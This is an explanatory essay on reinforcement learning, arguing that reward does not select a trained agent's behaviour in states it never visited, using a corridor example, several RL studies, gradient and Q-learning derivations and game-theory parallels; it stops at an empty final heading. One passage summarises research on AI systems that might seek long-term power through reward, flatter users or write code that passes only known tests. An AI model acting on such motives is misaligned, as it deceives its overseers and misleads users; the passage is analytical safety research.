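# What trained policies do in states they never visited, and whether that behaviour has a purpose

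## What does it mean to say that reward never selected a behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well things are going. A training procedure then changes the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Training covers only some of the situations an agent could face, but the agent will do something in the others too. Some argue that reward did not select the agent's behaviour in those other situations, because no reward ever depended on what the agent would do there. This argument competes with the common assumption that the agent acts there, as it does everywhere, in order to get reward.

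### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world at a given moment. In a maze, the state might be the layout of the walls and the agent's position. An action is a move the agent can make, such as a step to the left. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

An episode is one run of the agent through its environment, from a starting state to an end. At every step the environment gives the agent a reward, which is a single number, and the return is the total over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Training usually aims for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the episodes that policy would produce.

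In a small problem the policy can be a table with one row for each state, and updating one row leaves the others unchanged. Tables quickly become impractical as problems grow. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program could play through more than a tiny fraction of them. Most modern agents therefore use a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) that takes a description of the state and outputs action probabilities. The same parameters serve every state, so when training adjusts them in response to what happened in one state, behaviour also changes in many other states, including some the agent has never entered. The agent needs this generalisation to play backgammon positions it has not seen before.

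In the simplest methods, each round of training runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, scores each one by its reward, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actions taken in the better episodes become more probable. The policy itself need not receive the reward as an input. Saying that reward selected a behaviour in some state means that the agent's experience there, and the returns that followed, made that behaviour more probable than an alternative.

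### The argument

The thesis rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training changes a policy only in response to sampled experience, that is, the states the agent visited, the actions it took and the rewards it received.
2. Two policies that behave alike in every sampled state earn the same reward in training.
3. Reward therefore cannot have favoured one of them over the other for what it does anywhere else.

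The second premise follows from how an episode comes about. OpenAI gives the probability of an episode τ under a policy π as

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the probability of the starting state, the first factor in the product is the probability that the environment moves from one state to the next, and the last is the probability that the policy takes the action it took. The policy enters the formula only through its choices in states that occur in the episode. If two policies agree on every state that either could meet in training, each episode has the same probability under both, so their expected returns are identical. Actual training uses a finite sample of episodes, and with the same random draws the two policies would have produced the same episodes and collected the same rewards.

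Besides a policy, some methods may also learn to predict future reward, or learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The agent can then evaluate actions in states it has never visited. But its predictions about those states generalise from the experience it sampled, and no reward from those states has corrected them.

Even when training selects whole policies, reward does not select their moves for positions that never came up. Evolutionary methods come closest to selecting whole policies. They play many games with each of several candidate policies, keep the winners and discard the rest. A winner's unused moves survive only because they belong to the same policy as the moves that won. A rival with the same winning moves and different unused ones would have survived just as well.

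The same reasoning applies to motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* has two components. The first is that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection. The second is a set of implicit priors, meaning that some patterns are more likely to arise than others. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three families of motivation that are all maximally fit under the first component. One AI might want reward itself, or something close to it. Another might want long-term power and seek reward as a means to it. A third might have a bundle of narrower drives, such as flattering the user and writing code that passes only the known tests. The follow-up *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that all three can produce the same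 behaviour in training. When they do, reward gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

### The assumption on the other side

People who work with these systems often speak as if reward explained everything an agent does. OpenAI remarks that it is not uncommon to say that "the policy is trying to maximize reward". *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the most ambitious defence of this view. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded by relief from hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff rivals about them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and perhaps to persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues say a strength of the hypothesis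 is that it explains why an ability exists. On their account, an animal can tell crocodiles from logs because this helps it avoid being eaten.

Silver and colleagues do not claim that a reward-maximising learner has an adaptive reason for everything it does in every state. Their hypothesis is about the broad abilities of an agent that keeps learning in a rich environment. They also note that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so it cannot get this knowledge from its own experience. Evolution can supply the knowledge because many earlier gazelles met lions, but a network that started from random weights has no ancestors to inherit it from.

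Even if training finds a policy with the highest possible expected return, reward has not selected what that policy does in states it never reaches from its starting states. Expected return is an average over the episodes the policy produces, and those episodes don't include the unreached states. Usually many policies share the highest return, and they can differ in any way in those states.

A subtler version of the assumption relies on meta-learning, in which training produces a policy that learns as it runs. The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes the objection that, because of meta-learning, even plain policy-gradient training can yield agents that do optimise reward. This could well happen, and such an agent might seek reward in a state it had never seen. Reward would then help explain its behaviour there. But a second agent that sought reward in every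 familiar state and wandered aimlessly in unfamiliar ones would have scored just as well in training, so something other than the reward must explain why training produced the first agent and not the second.

### A corridor with a side room

In a small example, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor and makes three moves, each left or right. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right-hand end on the third move, which requires moving right every time, and otherwise it earns nothing. A door in the wall leads to a side room, but the door stayed shut in every training episode, so the room is an unvisited state.

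The probability that the agent goes right in state s is the logistic function of w·φ(s), which is 1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ(s))). This function maps zero to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100% and large negative numbers to nearly 0%. The features φ(s) are two numbers that describe the state, and w holds one weight for each feature. The features are (1, 0) in the corridor and (1, 1) in the side room.

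Training has raised the first weight from 0 to 4. In the corridor w·φ(s) is then 4, and the agent goes right 98.2% of the time. It makes three right moves in a row with probability 0.982³, so its expected return is 0.947. The second weight doesn't affect these results, because the feature it multiplies is always zero in the corridor. For the same reason, no reward could change that weight, and it keeps the value the programmer first gave it.

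In the side room, w·φ(s) is the sum of the two weights. If the second weight is 0, the sum is 4 and the agent goes right 98% of the time there too. If it is −8, the sum is −4 and the agent goes right only 2% of the time. A third agent uses a table instead of shared weights, with separate entries for the corridor and the side room. The corridor entry is now 4, but training never updated the side-room entry, so it is still 0 and the agent goes right half the time there.

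| Agent | Goes right in the corridor | Goes right in the side room | Expected training return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, second weight 0 | 98% | 98% | 0.947 |
| Shared weights, second weight −8 | 98% | 2% | 0.947 |
| Separate table entries | 98% | 50% | 0.947 |

The choice in the side room could matter a great deal. If a step to the right there led into a pit, the first agent would almost always fall in and the second would almost always escape. Their training returns would still be identical, but only because the door was shut during training. If the door had been open and the agent had gone through it often enough, the pit would have lowered some returns and training would have pushed the second weight down.

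Reward was still one cause of what each agent does in the side room. Before training, with both weights at 0, the first agent would have gone right in that room 50% of the time, and practice in the corridor raised that to 98%. The same practice raised the second agent's figure from 0.03% to 2%. But no return ever depended on a move in the side room, so reward did not select either result and was equally compatible with the opposite one. Programmers tend to start weights near zero, so a trained agent is more likely to resemble the first agent than the second. That prediction depends on the features and the starting values, and reward contributes only the corridor's weight.

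### Unselected, random and purposeless

Behaviour like that of the first two agents in the side room is unselected extrapolation, meaning that it results from generalisation and reward never favoured it over an alternative. The argument so far does not support the further claims that such behaviour is random or has no purpose, although writers who accept the argument sometimes make them.

Of the three agents, only the one with the table acts at random in the side room. The other two are exactly as regular there as they are in the corridor, and their behaviour is almost completely predictable to anyone who knows their weights. But the relation between their behaviour and the reward is arbitrary, since the same reward fits either of them.

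Real networks can show the same regularity. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze with no other objects. Most of the agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. As Brown and Young point out, the training objective placed no constraint on these choices, so they could have followed no pattern. Yet when the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time. Objects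 from an agent's own training can account for only part of this, since at most 45 of the 276 pairs include one. The agents had something close to a consistent ranking of objects, most of which they had never been rewarded for reaching.

The fact that reward never selected a behaviour does not by itself show that the behaviour has no purpose. A commuter who finds the usual street closed may take a turning for the first time. Nothing in the past rewarded that turning, but the commuter takes it to get home. Consistency does not show that a behaviour has a purpose, either. The first agent goes right in the side room very consistently, but only because of a weight of 4 that it acquired in the corridor; it has no representation of anything it could be said to want. Concluding that an unselected behaviour has no purpose requires an extra premise, for instance that a behaviour has a purpose only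 if its effects explain why it was kept. Some philosophers defend a view of that kind and others reject it, and we cannot settle the disagreement with the mathematics of training.

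## Which states count as never visited?

The agent had certainly never visited the side room in the corridor example, because the door stayed shut in every training episode. States are harder to classify if the agent visited them only early in training, or if they differ by a few pixels from thousands of screens it has seen. Whether reward could have selected the agent's behaviour in a state depends on details like these.

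### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the states of an environment by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent encounters, with a probability above a small threshold α, when it follows its learned policy from a training start. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach but the agent's own policy does not. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy reaches from the training starts. A state is valid only if the environment's rules define what happens next, so a screen of random pixels does not count as an unreachable state of a video game.

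For each kind of state, Witty and colleagues defined a kind of success. Let v_π(s) be the average return the agent actually obtains from state s, v̂(s) the agent's own estimate of that return, and v*(s) the best average return any policy could obtain. The agent succeeds in s if

|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β

for some small δ and β. In other words, its estimate is accurate and its behaviour is close to the best possible. Success in all on-policy states is repetition, success in all off-policy states is interpolation, and success in all unreachable states is extrapolation. For interpolation and extrapolation, the conditions must hold for every first action the agent could take. Only extrapolation requires the agent to generalise. An agent that stores its values in a table could achieve both repetition and interpolation by visiting every reachable state often enough.

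This partition depends on which states policies could reach, not on which states the agent visited in training. Unreachable states are always unvisited, but the other two classes can each contain both visited and unvisited states. For example, a backgammon agent following its final policy will often meet positions that never came up in training.

| Kind of state | Could it have occurred in training? | Example from the corridor |
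|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Yes, though a finite training run may have missed it | One step along the corridor after one move |
| Off-policy | Yes, during exploration or under an earlier policy | Still at the left end after one move |
| Unreachable | No | The side room behind the shut door |

### Early visits and visits that earned nothing

The trained corridor agent goes left on its first move in only 1.8% of episodes. If α is 5%, the left end with two moves remaining is therefore an off-policy state. But before training the agent went left half the time, so it entered this state in about half of its earliest episodes. It earned nothing in any of them, since two moves cannot take it to the far end. The partition still puts this state in the same class as off-policy states the agent never entered.

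A visit that brings no reward can still change the policy. The simplest training rule multiplies each adjustment by the return, so an episode with a return of zero changes nothing directly. Most methods first subtract an average return. Suppose the untrained corridor agent plays eight episodes and succeeds in one. The average return is 0.125, so the success is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below. Training then makes the actions in the failed episodes less probable, but states the agent never entered contribute nothing to the update.

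The comparison only works if the returns differ. If all eight episodes fail, which happens about 34% of the time with the untrained agent, every return equals the average and the update is zero. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes this problem in recent methods that compare a group of attempts at the same task. When the agent cannot yet reach the rewarded states, all the attempts fail and provide no learning signal. An agent can therefore visit a state many times without reward reinforcing anything it did there.

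What an agent learns from states it visits early in training can last into the final policy, but later training can also undo it. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this with a small maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward of 1 and which gives −1. A trained agent takes one route after green and another after purple. Its location then reveals which goal is correct, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. The researchers tested the agents in a version with a patch of ice that pushed them from one route to the other. The resulting combinations of signal and location were also possible in the original maze, so these states were off-policy rather than unreachable.

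Agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience, improved on the icy maze at first, then got worse as they settled into their preferred routes. Deep Q-networks (DQNs) predict the return of each action and learn from a stored buffer of past experience. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 experiences kept choosing the correct goal on the ice, but those that stored only the latest 10,000 also got worse. Exploration ended after 20,000 steps, so the smaller buffer soon held no experience from exploration.

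The learning rule also affects how much a rare visit counts. An action's advantage is its predicted return minus the average for the group of states that the agent treats as the same. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) showed that the size of the advantage is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the share of the group made up by that combination of state and action. The factor is 0.01 for a combination that makes up 99% of the group and 0.99 for one that makes up 1%. In three small environments, agents trained with advantages coped when something forced them off their usual path, while agents trained with predicted returns did not. Batch size and other implementation choices also affected what the agents learned.

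If an agent visited a state during training, reward could have shaped its behaviour there, but what the agent does in that state now may have other causes.

### The Amidar study

Witty and colleagues applied their partition to agents that played Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of tracks and scores the first time it covers each line segment. The episode ends if the player touches any of five enemies. The researchers built their own version, Intervenidar, in which they could move or remove enemies, fill in segments and place the player anywhere. They trained DQNs on the normal game, then tested them starting from other states.

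They produced off-policy states in three ways:

- **Human starts:** four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from a point in their recorded play.
- **Agent swaps:** the agent took over partway through a game that a different trained agent had been playing.
- **Random actions:** the agent played normally for a while, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed its own policy.

They produced unreachable states by changing the game before play began: removing one to four enemies, moving one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, adding a segment, filling in up to four of the 88 segments, or starting the player in a different place.

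In the study's main example, filling in one segment reduced the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though the change put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. When the researchers filled in segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any segment. These were capability failures, since the agent did not competently pursue another goal.

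To check whether the altered games were simply harder, the researchers trained a separate agent on each alteration. The agent trained with filled segments scored 77% of the original agent's score in the normal game, and the one trained with random starting positions scored 90%, so those two versions were quite learnable. The agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, so poor scores in that version are weak evidence of a failure to generalise.

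The original agent also always overestimated future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in the normal game its estimates had small errors in both directions. It never received rewards from unreachable states that could correct its estimates, which helps explain how large errors could persist there, but not why the errors all went in the same direction.

The agent's performance also varied among states it had never visited. The researchers measured how far the activity of the network's last layer in each test state was from its activity in training states. The agent did worst where this distance was greatest, which was in states with filled segments or new starting positions.

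The most effective remedy was beginning each training episode with 50 random actions. This nearly doubled the reward from human starts and from all the unreachable states, and the resulting agent beat the original in every condition. Random actions from the normal start can lead only to reachable states, so training in more of those states improved the agent's behaviour in states it could not have visited.

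The study covered one game and one family of learning methods, but later work has found similar weaknesses in other games and methods. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the memory of Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball approaches the agent. Earlier research found that agents often judge the ball's height from that paddle. Every learning method they tested did significantly worse across the altered games. In a comparison on 15 games, people improved on 13 of the altered versions, while even the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance on 10. Each of these agents had trained on a single game, so the results do not show how agents with broader training would behave.

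### How reachable states affect unreachable ones

In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a nonzero chance of leading to it from a starting state used in training. They propose an explanation for why visiting more reachable states helps in unreachable ones, but acknowledge that an agent could act perfectly in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly elsewhere.

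Their example is a cross-shaped grid in which the agent must reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starts the agent at the tip of a different arm. On the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the correct move, so the agent can learn to respond to colour instead of position. Agents trained with PPO solved all four tasks but often failed when the background had a new colour. The grid also lets the agent move directly from the tip of one arm to the next. If it wanders between arms before heading for the centre, it visits every arm with every background colour, and the colour no longer predicts the correct move.

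The Explore-Go method makes the agent wander in this way. Each episode opens with an exploration phase of random length that ignores reward, and the main agent trains only on what happens afterwards. On the cross, this greatly improved performance with new colours. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, it made no clear difference in 11 games, apparently improved performance in three and apparently reduced it in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that the exploration phase often failed to reach sufficiently varied states.

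A follow-up suggests that the number of states visited is only part of the explanation. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) used a grid of four connected rooms, small enough to list every state. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. One rival method, which explored throughout training, tried more of the possible combinations of state and action than Explore-Go did, but it performed worse on the new layouts and predicted return less accurately. Such methods estimate the value of a state partly from their estimate for the next state, which may itself be poorly trained, so an exploratory visit can teach the agent a wrong value. Weltevrede and colleagues say that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of coverage from that of accuracy.

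The new layouts in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training layouts, so an unreachable state may be an ordinary one, such as a state in the next level of a game.

### Is every state new?

States rarely recur exactly except in small puzzles. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, and a camera almost never produces the same image twice. If "unvisited" means that the exact state never occurred in training, then nearly everything a robot or camera-based agent does after training is unselected, including what it does well. The thesis would then be true but almost useless, because it would apply equally to routine competence and bizarre mistakes.

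One might reply that most new states lie between familiar ones. The usual way to make this precise is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull is a case of interpolation and a point outside it is a case of extrapolation. (Witty and colleagues use these words differently, for success in off-policy and unreachable states.)

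In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the number of training samples needed for a new one to fall inside grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion when d is 100. Even in a trained image network's learned representation, when the researchers used just 30 of the 512 numbers that represent each picture, only about 1% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. Image classifiers work well on such pictures, so the researchers concluded that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of failure.

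Novelty is a matter of degree. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that ordinary test images lie outside the convex hull of their training set but much closer to it than random data would. Natural images seem to occupy a thin, curved region within the space of possible images. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), most predictions are probably close to interpolation within that region, even though they extrapolate beyond the hull.

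Whether a state counts as new also depends on the features used to describe it. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the children's game of hot and cold. The agent searches an endless grid and learns after each move only whether it got warmer or colder. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and farther away in testing, where it soon has a history of moves and signals that never occurred in training. But to play almost perfectly, it only needs to sort its histories into eight directions of movement, all of which it can learn close to the goal, so its situation is familiar when described by direction.

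The training data do not determine which description of the inputs is right. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network to predict the sine of x for x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. When the input was x itself, the average error on the test range was 156%. When the inputs were the sine and cosine of x, the error was 0.3%, because these inputs repeat the values they took in training. Both versions fitted the training range equally well. However, there is a polynomial that nearly matches the sine on the training range but departs from it outside. If that polynomial had been the true function, the second network's predictions would have been 99.8% wrong. Its success depended on an assumption about which inputs are alike, which the training data could not confirm.

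The corridor example has the same structure. The side room counts as more corridor if we use only the first of the example's two features. If we use both, it is a new point that lies outside even the flat space extending through the training points, because it varies in a direction in which they never varied. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls this hyperpolation. Training rewarded going right in the corridor, but the reward had no influence on whether the side room should count as the same kind of place.

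These replies keep the thesis from being trivial, but they also weaken it. It no longer supports a sharp line between selected and unselected behaviour, and novelty alone doesn't show that an agent will behave badly. When a new state closely resembles many visited ones, reward has reinforced the agent's general way of responding, and the features extend that response to the new state. It is still strictly true that no reward depended on the agent's response in that particular state, but this is seldom important.

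The thesis matters more where further training of the same kind would not correct a mistake. If the agent behaves badly in a new state that resembles those it regularly meets, more episodes will probably include similar states, where the same behaviour will lower its return. But more practice in the corridor would never change the weight that governs the side room. Mustakim and Lehnert argue more generally that even with unlimited data and computation, an agent would learn to solve only its training task.

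Even when histories are grouped into abstract states, some of those states may be missing from training. Mustakim and Lehnert assume that the agent's predictions about the missing states are arbitrary.

### How to check where an agent has been

The most direct way to find out whether an exact state occurred in training is to log every state and action, but outside evaluators often have no access to such a log. Witty and colleagues point out that an agent may have visited an off-policy state without the evaluator knowing. A replay buffer is an incomplete record because it usually discards its oldest contents first. In the four-room experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues therefore measured how much of the environment the agent had ever explored separately from how much was currently in its buffer. An evaluator without logs can still construct certainly new states by altering the training environment,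 as in the Amidar study.

In a small environment, the evaluator can turn the log into counts. It is best to count combinations of state and action, because an agent that took the same action on all of its thousand visits to a state never found out what the alternatives would have earned. Counts also help to show how much the gaps might matter. Mustakim and Lehnert prove a bound on the return an agent may lose by acting arbitrarily in histories it never observed. If it acts perfectly in all the others, the bound is

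loss ≤ d · V / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, V is the largest possible discounted return, and d is the share of time spent in unobserved histories, with later steps counting for less. When γ is 0.9 and d is 1%, the agent can lose at most 10% of V. When d is 10%, the bound equals V, so it guarantees nothing.

When states are images or continuous measurements, the exact number of visits to almost any state is zero or one. Researchers therefore group similar states or use approximate counts based on features, but the results depend on the features they choose.

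A third method finds the nearest training states in the agent's internal representation, as Witty and colleagues did with the last layer of their network. Another compares how the network's output in each state would respond to small changes in its parameters. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applies this method to a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The digits it had never seen did not form clear clusters, and accuracy tended to be higher when similarity to the training data was greater.

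Such distances can mislead when the agent ignores something important. In one of Suau's environments, the agent must collect a key before it opens a door at the end of a corridor. An agent that always collects the key first can learn to track only its location. Its representation is then the same at the door with or without the key, so the distance between those two states is zero, even if the state without the key never occurred in training.

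Two-dimensional plots of the representation can also be misleading. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight common plotting methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but the plots made the corners look like cases of interpolation. It is safer to measure distances in the full representation and compare them with distances in a separate description of the state, such as the contents of a game's memory. The evaluator must then decide which variables in that description matter.

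## Why does reward leave behaviour in unvisited states open?

In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, reward influences an agent's behaviour in a state in proportion to how often the agent visits that state. Reward therefore has no influence on behaviour in states the agent never visits, however much the choice of action there would matter. A short derivation proves this for methods that adjust the policy directly, and a similar result holds for methods that learn the value of each action.

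### The policy gradient

The state-visitation distribution d(s) measures how often a policy is in state s, with later visits counting for less. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define it as

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

Here γ is the discount factor, t counts steps from zero, and Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that an agent following the policy from a training start is in s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the values of d(s) add up to 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is always in s at step 0 but never afterwards, d(s) is 0.1. If the policy cannot reach s, d(s) is 0.

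Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number θ(s, a) for each action in each state. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(s, b))

Raising one number affects only its own state, where it makes that action more likely and the others less likely.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take. The advantage A(s, a), here calculated for a single state, is Q(s, a) − V(s). If we increase θ(s, a) very slightly, the expected return J changes as follows:

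1. The probability of a rises at the rate π(a | s) · (1 − π(a | s)), and the probability of every other action b falls at the rate π(a | s) · π(b | s).
2. Multiplying each rate by the Q of its action and adding the results gives the effect of the change on a single visit to s. The sum simplifies to π(a | s) · A(s, a).
3. A visit at step t happens with probability Pr(sₜ = s), and discounting multiplies its effect by γᵗ. Adding up over all steps gives a factor of d(s) / (1 − γ).

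The derivative is therefore

∂J / ∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Policy-gradient training changes each entry in proportion to this derivative. In the side room, the corridor agent with the table chooses evenly between left and right. If a step to the right there gave a reward of −100 and a step to the left gave 0, going right would have an advantage of −50. But d(s) is zero in the side room, so the derivative is zero and training never changes the entry.

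Training estimates the derivative from sampled episodes, so a reachable state that does not appear in them also contributes nothing. The gradient for a neural network is likewise an average over states, weighted by d(s). Training can still change what the network does in the side room, but nothing about the side room affects the direction of the change.

Rarely visited states pose a milder version of the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each state and a reward only at the far end. They prove that, for large enough H, if the agent chooses the useful action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With 602 states, this bound is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the agent's expected return is at least 75 below the best possible. Training would make almost no progress even if the gradient were calculated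 exactly.

Some methods do not scale their updates by d(s). For a softmax table, the natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient in a way that cancels d(s), so each entry changes according to its advantage, however rarely the agent visits the state. But this requires knowing the advantage, and Agarwal and colleagues exclude states that are unreachable from the start. In those states, the gradient and the quantity that rescales it are both zero, so the rule makes no change.

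### Q-learning

Q-learning does not adjust a policy directly. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Every other entry keeps its old value. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards are bounded and the learning rates shrink suitably.

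In their proof, each step of experience is a card in a deck, stacked in order, with the programmer's initial estimates on the bottom card. To value an action in a given state, the procedure searches down from the top for cards that record that action in that state. At each matching card, a biased coin flip determines whether to use the card or keep looking. If the agent never tried the action in that state, there is no matching card, so the search always reaches the bottom and returns the initial estimate.

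The initial estimates are often all zero, which leaves all the actions tied in any state the agent never entered. The agent's choice there depends on how the program breaks ties.

Guarantees on the speed of learning also fail for unvisited states. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, bound the amount of experience Q-learning needs. Their bound is inversely proportional to how often the agent tries its rarest combination of state and action, so it doubles if that combination becomes half as common. If the agent never tries the combination, the bound is infinite and, as *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) points out, the guarantee is vacuous.

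### Many policies are optimal

Continuing until training finds an optimal policy does not close the gap, since many policies can share the highest return. A standard result that Agarwal and colleagues use, the performance difference lemma, proves this. It expresses the difference in expected return between two policies as

J(π) − J(π′) = Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · A′(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) is the visitation distribution of π and A′ is the advantage under π′. Suppose π is optimal and π′ differs from it only in states that π never reaches. Those states drop out because d(s) is zero. In the others the two policies choose alike, and the average advantage of a policy's own choices is zero by definition. The whole sum is therefore zero, and π′ is also optimal.

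The number of optimal policies can be very large. If an optimal policy never reaches 20 of the states and has two actions available in each, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, ways to assign actions to those states without changing the return. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear control problem in which infinitely many controllers all minimise the training objective.

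*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) treats policies as equivalent if they differ only at unreachable combinations of state and time. It represents each group of equivalent policies by the one that always takes action 1 at those combinations, though any other convention would have worked equally well.

Maximising return from the usual start also leaves behaviour open in states that the agent visited in training, as long as the optimal policy avoids them. A policy that never approaches a cliff can be optimal even if it would walk over the edge if it were placed beside one. The agent may well have learned to step back because it went near the cliff in early episodes, but a policy can earn the maximum return from the usual start without this behaviour.

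*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a stronger standard, calling a policy uniformly optimal if it achieves the highest expected return from every possible distribution of starting states. At least one such policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, and most classical planning algorithms find one. These algorithms start with the rewards and transition probabilities for every state, so they can calculate the best action in a state without anyone visiting it. An agent that learns by trial and error does not have this information.

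The two standards coincide when every state has some chance of being the starting state. Agarwal and colleagues assume this when they prove that gradient ascent on a softmax table converges to the best value in every state. They leave open whether it would converge without the assumption. It might not, because a small d(s) slows learning in state s.

### Unreached positions in game theory

Grand-Clément compares uniform optimality with a concept from game theory, where the same gap appears. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy specifies a move for every position, including those that never arise when everyone follows the equilibrium. An equilibrium can include foolish moves in those positions.

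For example, suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that a rival has to itself. If the firm stays out, it earns 0 and the rival earns 2. If it enters, the rival can share the market, so that each earns 1, or start a price war, in which each loses 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the rival plans a price war and the firm stays out. The firm would lose by entering, and the rival has nothing to gain by changing a plan it never carries out. But if the firm did enter, the rival would earn more by sharing the market than by starting a price war.

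Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point where the player to move knows exactly what has happened. After entry, the rival does better by sharing, so the firm enters.

The economist Reinhard Selten had introduced perfect equilibria to exclude such behaviour in unreached subgames, but in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he explained that his definition left a gap. When a player cannot tell which of several positions the game has reached, none of those positions begins a subgame, so the definition may not constrain play there. Selten therefore supposed that players can make mistakes, as if their hands trembled, so that every available move has at least a tiny probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a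 limit of equilibria of such games as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

In the market example, suppose the firm means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The rival's expected payoff is 2(1 − ε) + ε if it plans to share and 2(1 − ε) − ε if it plans a price war. Planning to share is therefore better by 2ε whenever ε is above zero. The probability ε has the same role as d(s) in the policy gradient. It multiplies the benefit of the better move, so the benefit has no effect when ε is zero.

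Exploration noise works similarly in training. A common method makes the agent take a random action with some small probability, so it sometimes reaches states that its preferred actions would avoid. But the agent can learn from a tremble only when it happens, whereas a game theorist can calculate the best reply to an arbitrarily small one. If noise produces a particular wrong turn 5% of the time, a state that requires five such turns in a row will come up about once in 3.2 million attempts.

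Exploration can also happen without deliberate noise. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single update to a deep Q-network playing Atari games changed its preferred action in about 10% of the states in its stored experience. When they removed the agent's random actions, these changes often provided enough variety for it to perform well. When they also made the agent act with an older copy of the network that was updated only occasionally, performance often collapsed.

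Neither source of exploration can open a door that the environment keeps shut, because both affect only the agent's actions.

### Apparent exceptions

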